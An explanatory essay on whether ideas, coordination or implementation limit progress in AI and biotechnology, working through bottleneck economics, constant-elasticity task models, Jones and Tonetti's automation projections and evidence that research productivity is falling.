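# What limits technological progress in AI and biotechnology: ideas, coordination or implementation

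## The steps from an idea to a working technology

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with machines, medicines, materials and software. In artificial intelligence (AI), it means models that write better programs or answer harder questions. In biotechnology, which puts cells, genes and proteins to practical use, it mostly means new drugs, diagnostic tests and crops. Economists, scientists and the heads of AI companies disagree about what sets the pace. Some think good ideas are scarce, some think the labour and equipment for building and testing are scarce, and some blame the way universities, companies and governments organise research. Comparing these views requires a list of the steps between an idea and a product in ordinary use.

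### The steps

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide scientific work into four main stages: generating a question, generating an idea, generating a design, and testing. That covers research. A technology has further to go, so the full list runs to seven:

- Question: the choice of a problem, often because an observation clashes with what people expected.
- Idea: a possible answer, usually a new combination of things already familiar.
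- Design: a particular version of the idea, specific enough for somebody to make.
- Building: writing the code, synthesising the molecule, assembling the machine.
- Testing: trying the thing out to see whether it works.
- Approval: a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that people may use the thing.
- Adoption: the spread of a working technology into ordinary use.

Other writers divide the process differently, though the choice matters little. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists eight steps, including separate ones for reading the literature and communicating results. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), by marketing scholars, goes from ideation through screening, testing and consumer insight to diffusion, its word for adoption.

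Real projects repeat steps. DeBardeleben points out that a failed experiment may expose a flaw in the design, and an unexpected result may send the researcher back to form a new hypothesis. A project may therefore repeat a step a dozen times, so a step that takes a month each time would take a year in total.

One example from AI is the value function, which changes how a model learns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In reinforcement learning, a training method that works by reward, a model may take thousands of actions before it produces an answer. A grader scores the answer, and the training program uses that one score to adjust the model's behaviour at every action along the way. A value function is a running estimate of how well the attempt is going, which lets the model learn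 something before a long attempt ends. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece does not have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. In the design step, researchers decide what will produce the estimate and which problems to try it on. Engineers then write it into the training code and get it to run across many chips. Testing means training models with and without the change, using the same amount of computing, first in small runs and then in larger ones, because a gain at small scale can vanish at large scale. No agency licenses training methods, so approval is up to the company's managers, who decide whether to use the change in an expensive full-size run and, later, whether to release the resulting model. Adoption follows when other laboratories copy the method and customers use the models.

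Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their four stages with a new drug. The question arises because nobody knows of a small molecule that binds to a certain malfunctioning protein. The idea step draws on existing knowledge to identify a family of molecules that might contain one, and to define success. The design step picks particular candidates from that family. Chemists make them, and laboratory staff test whether they bind. Researchers then test for benefit and harm in cells, in animals and finally in people, through clinical trials. These tests get progressively slower. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that work on cells takes days or weeks, work on animals months or more, and work on people years. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration then weighs the results and decides whether the company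 may sell the drug. If it is approved, doctors still have to prescribe it and somebody has to pay for it.

A few broader terms group these steps. Idea generation means producing new theories, hypotheses, designs or methods worth trying, so it covers the question, the idea and the design. Implementation is turning an idea into something that works, such as by writing the code, running the experiment or building the product. Verification is finding out whether an idea, proof, program or drug candidate is correct or works, which includes learning from an experiment's results. Coordination means arranging people, data, money and rules so that many people's work adds up, and a project can suffer from a lack of it at any stage. Research effort is the amount of work that goes into looking for advances. Agrawal and colleagues measure it in scientists, other economists often measure it in money, and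 in AI the computing power that researchers use for trial runs also matters.

### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits overall progress, so improving it speeds progress and improving the others does much less. One way to find it is to add resources to one step at a time and see whether overall progress speeds up. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good.

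If a laboratory designs a hundred molecules a month but can test only ten, testing is the bottleneck. Hiring more designers would only add to the backlog of untested molecules, while a robot that doubles the rate of testing would double the number of results. Once the laboratory can test a hundred molecules a month, design becomes the bottleneck, and more testing capacity would go unused.

Suppose the designers in the example get better at their work but their number stays the same. If one design in a hundred succeeds, the laboratory needs about a hundred tests for each success, which takes ten months at ten tests a month. If one in twenty succeeds, it needs about twenty tests, which takes two months. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the expected length of the search is one divided by the chance that a single test succeeds, so good design makes up for slow testing. Better ideas make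 this laboratory five times as fast, while more ideas of the same quality would not speed it up. This distinction runs through the whole dispute, because people who call ideas scarce usually mean better ideas, while people who call them plentiful are often thinking of the number.

The test can also give an unclear answer. Agrawal and colleagues treat the productivity of science as a product of four numbers, one for each stage. A low number at any stage lowers the total, but doubling any of the four doubles it, so strictly speaking no stage is the bottleneck. Economists who treat the steps as complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others, find instead that one weak step can hold back all the rest. Nobody can run the test on a whole industry, so people who disagree about the bottleneck have to infer the answer from indirect signs, such as how long each step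 takes or what happened when one input grew quickly and the others did not.

### The main positions

Some people think ideas and theory are scarce. In their view, there are now enough machines and money to try most proposals, but too few proposals are worth trying. Sutskever took this side in his interview with Patel, saying that there are now more companies than ideas, though he also said that computing power and engineering can hold research back.

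Nathan DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, holds the view that engineering and experiments are scarce. He argues that if machines did nearly all of science's computer-based work better and more cheaply than people, hypotheses, software and analysis would become abundant, but experiments, observations and well-supported conclusions would stay rare. He also counts accountable institutions as scarce, so he partly shares the view discussed next.

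Some people think progress is limited mainly by a shortage of organisation and institutions. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick argue that science lacks dedicated institutions for building tools that many researchers would share. In 2021 they founded a nonprofit, Convergent Research, to set up such institutions, each with a team of engineers working to remove a particular bottleneck.

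These people disagree about where an additional dollar or researcher would do the most good, but they all think the other steps require money and work too.

### Why the answer matters for AI

AI already makes some steps easier, and how much that speeds up the whole process depends on whether those steps were limiting it. A system that can propose a thousand plausible drug targets overnight could greatly speed up a field that lacks good proposals, but in a field that lacks laboratory time it would only add to the targets waiting to be tested.

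A serious objection to treating AI as a tool for one step is that choosing among proposals and checking results also take reasoning, so an AI good enough to flood a field with hypotheses should make the later steps easier too. DeBardeleben raises this objection to his own argument and replies that the limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an institution's authority to accept a risk. His reply is convincing for a telescope with a fixed observing schedule, but weaker where better reasoning would reduce the number of measurements needed, as with the designers above.

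Forecasts of AI's effect differ widely. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

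The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation behind Acemoglu's figure. He assumes that tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP and that firms can profitably automate 23% of them, at an average cost saving of 27%. Multiplying these by labour's share of the value produced, 53.5%, gives 0.66%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times as much. Acemoglu has stood by the low estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported in June that he still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, adding 1% or 1.5% to GDP. In October, according to Business Today's *'AI won't take your job anytime soon'*, he called his figure "no more than a guesstimate".

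That formula measures what happens when firms use AI for work they already do, and it doesn't cover discovery. Agrawal and colleagues note that Acemoglu deliberately left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. Amodei's forecast is about that omitted effect, so the two numbers do not directly contradict each other, and the 0.66% is poor evidence about how fast research can go. The disagreement is over whether AI will change research soon, and whether laboratories, trials and firms can keep up if it does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, yet they think that growth of 4–5% a year in advanced economies is a far more reasonable guess for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more.

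### Different fields, different times

Whether ideas or execution limits progress may depend on the field. In his 2025 essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy sorts the things that slow a field down into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification, including regulation. He suggests that insight and routine labour account for perhaps 90% of the delay in pure mathematics, and that AI could plausibly speed the field up tenfold. He expects AI to design promising drug candidates in hours, but he expects the path from there to patients to take years. In commercial aviation, he thinks AI can address about 30% of the delay. Even perfect AI would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because companies would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace their fleets. He offers these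 percentages as guesses for the sake of argument and warns that his categories depend on one another, so his ordering of the fields is easier to believe than the numbers.

The step that limits progress can also change over time within one field. Sutskever told Patel that AI researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked computers large enough to show that they worked. He thinks the field is now short of ideas rather than computers. Amodei expects a similar shift in biology, where slow experiments would at first hold back even a very capable AI. In time, the AI might work out how to learn from cells in a dish what today requires a live animal.

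## How one slow step limits overall progress

When a laboratory designs more molecules than it can test, the extra designs can't replace the missing tests. Economists call such inputs complements, and they call inputs that can replace each other substitutes. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If AI can do only part of the work of research, how much it could speed up research depends largely on how far a fast step can make up for a slow one.

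### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists usually describe the range between the two extremes with one formula. For two equally important tasks, in amounts x and y, it is:

total output = (½·x^ρ + ½·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula gives a kind of average of x and y, and ρ (rho) sets which kind. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so equal gains in x and y count equally. As ρ falls, the smaller amount counts for more. At ρ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, total output approaches the smaller amount, as with bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

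The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the same information on another scale: σ = 1/(1−ρ). It tells you how easily one input replaces the other. Below 1 the inputs are complements and above 1 they are substitutes. Suppose x and y both start at 1, and then x improves while y stays the same:

| ρ | σ | Output when x reaches 10 | Output when x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 5.5 | no limit |
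| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is below 0, output has a ceiling that no improvement in x can raise. The slow task is then a weak link, meaning that it holds back total output however well the other tasks go. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although the rest of the shuttle was extraordinarily well engineered.

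### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin F. Jones applies the formula to research. He treats a research project as a long list of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and the laboratory gives each task to whichever costs less. The formula, with ρ below 0, combines the finished tasks into research effort.

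Research effort R then enters an idea production function, whose general form is Ȧ = R^λ·A^(1−β), where A is the present level of technology and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises. Benjamin Jones in effect sets λ to 1, so doubling the effort doubles the speed. The laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines in the way that gives the fastest progress.

Three numbers then determine what AI does for the laboratory:

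- γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that AI performs.
- C is its cost advantage on them, or how many times as much work a dollar buys from AI as from people.
- ρ is the strength of the bottlenecks, where a lower number means stronger ones. Benjamin Jones writes it as θ.

His γ covers every research machine, microscopes included, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if AI is the only machine. His Proposition 1 then gives the best growth rate that a budget D can buy:

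growth rate = constant × D ÷ [γ·(μ/M)^s + (1−γ)·(w/H)^s]^(1/s), where s = ρ/(ρ−1)

Here μ/M is the cost of a unit of work from AI and w/H is the cost of the same unit from a person. If people do everything, γ is 0 and the whole bracket comes down to w/H. Dividing the first growth rate by this all-human one cancels the constant and the budget. What is left depends on the ratio of the two costs, which is 1/C:

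speed-up = [γ·C^(−s) + 1 − γ]^(−1/s)

At ρ = −1, s is one half. When no task can replace another, s is 1. The formula then gives these speed-ups over an all-human budget:

| Share of tasks AI does | Bottleneck | C = 10 | C = 100 | AI costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | ρ = −1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Half | no replacement | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | ρ = −1 | 6.8 | 27.7 | 100 |
| 90% | no replacement | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

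The last column is the easiest to check by hand. If AI does half the tasks for free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, so it gets twice as much human work on each remaining task. When no task can replace another, progress only doubles. At ρ = −1, the laboratory can also do extra free tasks to partly make up for the scarce human work, which doubles progress again. With 90% of the tasks free, each effect multiplies progress by ten.

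Raising the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90% matters far more than any improvement on the tasks it already does. An AI that does half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost speeds up overall progress by a factor of 3.3, while one that does 90% of them at a tenth of the human cost speeds it up by a factor of 6.8.

### The marginal return to intelligence

Real laboratories already use machines, so a comparison with an all-human budget overstates what is left to gain. Benjamin Jones therefore also works from present spending. He shows that, for small improvements, the "marginal returns to intelligence", Amodei's phrase for how much being smarter helps with a task, equal the machines' share of the research budget. If machines take a third of the budget and become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by about a third of 1%.

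In the United States and other rich countries, wages make up about two thirds of research spending. The rest also covers buildings and materials, so AI's share is less than a third. The return on improving machines also shrinks as they get better, because laboratories need to spend less and less on the tasks the machines do.

For large improvements he goes back to the full formula. At ρ = −1, with a third of spending on machines, making every current machine infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, leaving the rest to things like particle accelerators and centrifuges, the figure would fall to 1.44. That would still raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, making people about 50 times richer after 150 years rather than about 15 times.

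To make progress ten or a hundred times faster, AI has to take over work that people do now. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would go 4 times faster, and at 90% it would go 225 times faster. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. At ρ = −1, AI can't do this until it takes over about half of what human researchers do today, however productive it is. At 60% of the human tasks, machines have to become about a hundred times more productive, and at 80% only about ten times.

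All of these are immediate effects. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, the lasting gain is smaller.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Everything above depends on ρ, and Benjamin Jones has three kinds of evidence that it is around −1. The most direct is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated ρ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below 0 in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, their estimates come from comparing teams with different members, and how a strong researcher's work combines with a weak colleague's may be a poor guide to how AI's work combines with a laboratory's.

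His second argument, from experience, is that computers do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on his paper, makes a similar point about particle physics, where computing transformed some of the main tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people. I find this second argument the most persuasive of the three because it concerns machines rather than teams.

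The third argument is Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much a whole program speeds up when some of its parts do. Benjamin Jones treats the law as a case of ρ = −1 because it is a harmonic mean of the parts' speeds, but it fits his model less well than this suggests. Under Amdahl's law, a program that runs 90% of its work infinitely fast finishes ten times sooner. The speed-up table gives a hundred for ρ = −1, and gives ten only when no task can replace another. The lower figures are therefore safer for a project that has to go through every step in order.

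Benjamin Jones would like AI researchers to measure these numbers directly. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, usually report the percentage of correct answers. This is an ordinary average, so a failed step lowers the score only slightly, even where one mistake would ruin the project. He prefers tests that break real research into parts. In PaperBench, a 2025 test, AI systems tried to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, which the test's designers had split into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system scored 21%. If AI did 21% of tasks at no cost and ρ were −1, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.6. Newer systems would presumably score higher.

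He also argues that bottlenecks apply at two levels, which he calls the "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back fast ones within a field, and slow fields hold back fast ones across the economy, because people need food, housing and care as well as software. Similarly, a cure for heart disease adds fewer years of life than one might hope if dementia and cancer remain uncured.

### The same argument for the whole economy

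Charles Jones of Stanford University observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Over the same decades, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

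*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) gives the argument a full model. The economy's output comes from a fixed list of tasks, which combine through the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.3 (ρ ≈ −2.3), making them strong complements. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine just when its cost falls to the worker's. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than a worker would have. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not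 have happened, even with the old machines improving as fast as they did.

Charles Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with machinery. One survey of that literature finds an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of shifting new tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti also use data on computers, whose share of income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite an enormous increase in computing power. This would be expected if σ is below 1, because the price of computing would then fall faster than its use grows.

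The weakest part of the work is the measure of how many tasks firms have automated, which Charles Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in their January draft. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them. Its answers put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1.

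### Slow growth, then possibly an explosion

In the model's projections, AI automates the production of ideas as well as goods. More ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The projections cover two speeds of automation. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace of private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year.

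At the slower speed, output per person in the January draft is 4% above its old trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. The March draft lowered the later figure to 13% in 2060, with growth reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Both drafts carry a warning that the numbers may change, and Charles Jones and Tonetti published a further edition in November through the National Bureau of Economic Research. At the faster speed, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income here means that no weak links remain in the model to limit growth, and it should not be taken literally.

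At the slower speed, whether a few tasks always need people makes almost no difference for the first 75 years but is decisive after that. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class, infinite machine productivity on the other 95% would raise output about 3.6 times. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

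In Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so automation reaches both at once. The model therefore cannot represent a world in which AI automates the work of AI laboratories years before it reaches kindergartens, which is the case many AI researchers have in mind.

### What infinite software would be worth

A simpler calculation illustrates the argument without forecasting. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP (unrelated to the exponent s above) and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1/(1−s).

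Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Charles Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, half of the two thirds that goes to labour. At the same σ, infinite cognitive work would raise output by 50%, since 1/(1−⅓) is 1.5. The gain depends heavily on σ. It is a little under 20% at their preferred value of 0.3, and output more than triples at 0.75.

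The 50% figure may also be too low because the rule leaves everything else unchanged, which in effect assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work stop working. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would double under the formula with σ = 0.5. Retraining half the workforce would take years, so 50% makes more sense as a short-run figure than a long-run one.

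The formula is also asymmetric, since slowing a task down can reduce output far more than speeding it up raises it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes two figures from recent work by Charles Jones and Tonetti: making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times more productive adds less than 1% to output, while making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The loss again depends on σ, and the constant-elasticity formula gives 68% at σ = 0.2 but about 39% at 0.3. Neely's example is a single new router in Arkansas that flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and stopped flights across the country. Charles Jones argues that weak links may also slow AI's benefits and speed up its risks, because an attacker has to break only one of them.

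### Could automation simply come faster?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but still expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario of the edition under review, because it expects automation to come earlier than he does. Jones's model cannot settle this dispute over its inputs, because both of the speeds it uses are based on past rates. If AI takes over tasks faster than computers ever did, the same equations give faster growth.

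In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports its surprise at how quickly growth exploded in GATE, its model of automation and growth. This does not require AI to automate a very high share of tasks, because a firm can add AI workers much faster than a country can add people. The weak-link formula is partly consistent with this. In Benjamin Jones's version, free AI on half the tasks is enough to quadruple the pace of research when ρ = −1. The serious disagreement is over how soon AI will do half the tasks and how easily people and money can move to the other half.

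Moll and Imas defend their much lower growth forecast by noting that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. But their claim is about GDP, which is a poor measure of progress in a single field. If infinite software would add 2% to GDP, software research could speed up enormously with little effect on GDP.

Charles Jones is more open to fast growth than his critics sometimes suggest. In the published version of his essay, which appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Charles Jones, 2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. He expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall between an explosion and business as usual. He also discloses that Anthropic approached him after he finished the essay, and that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

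### Could AI find a way round the slow task?

Charles Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks in their model, even though inventions often make a task unnecessary. They argue that most inventions are new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, a better procedure raises productivity at that task, so historical rates of productivity growth already include the effect of past workarounds.

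This works well for ploughing but less well for research, where a good enough prediction can replace a measurement altogether. Better designs, for example, can cut the number of tests a laboratory needs. This could be called a gain in the productivity of testing, but it comes from the design step, and the model has no way for one step to improve another. Still, Benjamin Jones's example of AlphaFold suggests some caution about such gains. This AI system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made one important task in drug design radically faster, but he does not think that this alone has sped up drug design as a whole by very much.

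### Is σ really that low?

If σ were 1 or more, a large enough gain on a single task could raise output to any level, and the weak-link argument would fail. The value of σ may also change as automation spreads. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues modelled the spread of computer vision, where a firm has to pay to train a system before it can use it. They project that by 2035 the technology will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment. Over that period, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, so AI replaces workers easily at first and less easily later.

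That elasticity is between people and AI, whereas Charles Jones and Tonetti's σ is between tasks. They expect the elasticity between people and AI to be higher because firms can hand new tasks to AI, so the two results are compatible. But the results suggest that evidence from a technology's early years will make substitution look easier than it turns out to be.

Two pieces of evidence for a low σ are falling payments to computers and the failure of economics to speed up along with matrix inversion. Both come from machines that became vastly better at a fairly narrow set of tasks. They are good evidence that the gains from excelling at a few tasks are limited, but weak evidence about a machine that keeps adding tasks, which is what AI companies are trying to build. Estimates of σ for those companies' own laboratories disagree.

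## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether each advance makes the next one harder to find. How much of the speed-up in Benjamin Jones's model would last depends on the answer. If advances do get harder to find, the evidence seems to support the view that good ideas are scarce. But most of that evidence measures growth, which depends on building, testing and adoption as well as on ideas.

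### The idea production function

The idea production function links research effort to the speed of progress:

Ȧ = R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is again the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or an economy's total factor productivity, and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises.
- R is research effort, usually a number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Below 1 they make less than that, for instance because some of them repeat each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.
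- β (beta) sets how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

A constant in front of R, left out here, sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, A drops out of the equation, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. If β is above 0, the growth rate they produce falls as A rises. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher still adds more to A in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, because A^(1−β) rises with A. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

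For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate, so λ times the growth of R must equal β times the growth of A. Rearranging gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 2, and that technology improves by 2% a year, which doubles it in about 35 years. By then A^β has quadrupled, so improving technology by another 2% takes four times as many researchers as it did at the start. Quadrupling the number of researchers in 35 years means increasing it by about 4% a year, and the formula gives half of that, 2%, as the rate of technological progress. If λ were 0.5, the field would need sixteen times as many researchers after 35 years, or about 8% more every year.

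If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow but never stop. In the first version of the example, technology would take 75 years to double and another 300 to double again. The effect of a one-off boost to research effort fades in a similar way. If AI made research effort ten times as large and effort then went back to growing at its old rate, progress would at first be ten times as fast, but technology would end up only about 3.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. The ratio λ/β therefore matters a lot for AI, and researchers have tried to measure it in AI too.

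The economist Paul Romer, whose 1990 growth model later won him a Nobel prize, in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, says in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* that Romer did so largely for mathematical convenience, and because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million in 1987. With β at 0, growth should have become about five times as fast, but nothing like that had happened. Jones proposed letting β be larger than 0.

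### Measuring the decline

A defender of Romer's model could reply that the whole economy is the wrong place to look, because the extra researchers may have spread out over more and more products, so that each product had as many researchers as before and improved as fast. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the American Economic Review, 2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested this by looking at single fields.

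"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. The paper usually measures effort as R&D spending divided by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of such people that the money could have hired, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers. Dividing by income is necessary because wages rise along with technology. Without this adjustment, research would seem to be getting less productive even if a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going forever.

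Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Using the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by the same factor. The estimate depends on which R&D is included. Their narrowest industry-wide measure gives a fall by a factor of 8, and their broadest gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's R&D.

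"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in American yields of each crop with public and private R&D on that crop. For medicine, it measures output as the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease. Research spending by disease is hard to obtain, so the paper measures effort by the number of scientific publications about the disease, then repeats the analysis with only publications on clinical trials.

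| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | rose by 1.7 | −0.9 |
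| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | – |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1 | 4.8 | – |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 | – |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |

The medical figures are the least reliable because scientists may publish more papers per discovery than they used to, and the two measures of effort give very different answers for cancer. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006.

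These cases don't rule out that ideas run out in every field while people keep opening new fields, as steam power gave way to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore return to the whole economy, this time treating all growth as the invention of new products. Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown by a factor of 23, while growth in total factor productivity has slowed by a factor of less than two. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growing at the same rate.

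"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines publicly traded American firms, using growth in sales, employment and stock-market value as rough measures of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, on average by 9 or 10% a year.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β is far lower for chips, because companies expanded chip research so quickly. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, research effort growing 6.8% a year should make transistor counts grow 34% a year, close to the actual 35%. In the whole economy, where β is 3.4, effort growing 4.3% a year should make productivity grow only about 1.3% a year. For the same percentage growth in research effort, transistor counts therefore grew about 17 times as fast as the economy's productivity (3.4 divided by 0.2).

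All of these estimates assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues argue that a lower λ would make the decline smaller but not remove it, and that research productivity would still be falling if research effort had grown half as fast. Their case for a decline is therefore stronger than their case for any particular value of β.

### The burden of knowledge

The equation does not explain why progress gets harder. One explanation is that people find the easy things first. A new drug, for example, has to be better than existing good drugs, which is one of several proposed reasons for the drug industry's falling productivity.

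Benjamin Jones proposed another explanation in 2009, the burden of knowledge. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn much of what is already known about it, and that amount keeps growing. They can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower part of the field. Narrow experts need colleagues who know the other parts, so teams get larger. Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing, as this account predicts. Crawford adds that specialisation makes it harder to connect distant fields, which matters if new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones.

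The two explanations have different consequences for AI. A system that has already read the literature could remove much of the difficulty if learning the field takes up most of the effort, but that reading would help much less if the easy discoveries are gone. The burden of knowledge also turns a problem of ideas into one of coordination, because what one person once knew is now spread over a team whose members have to explain things to each other.

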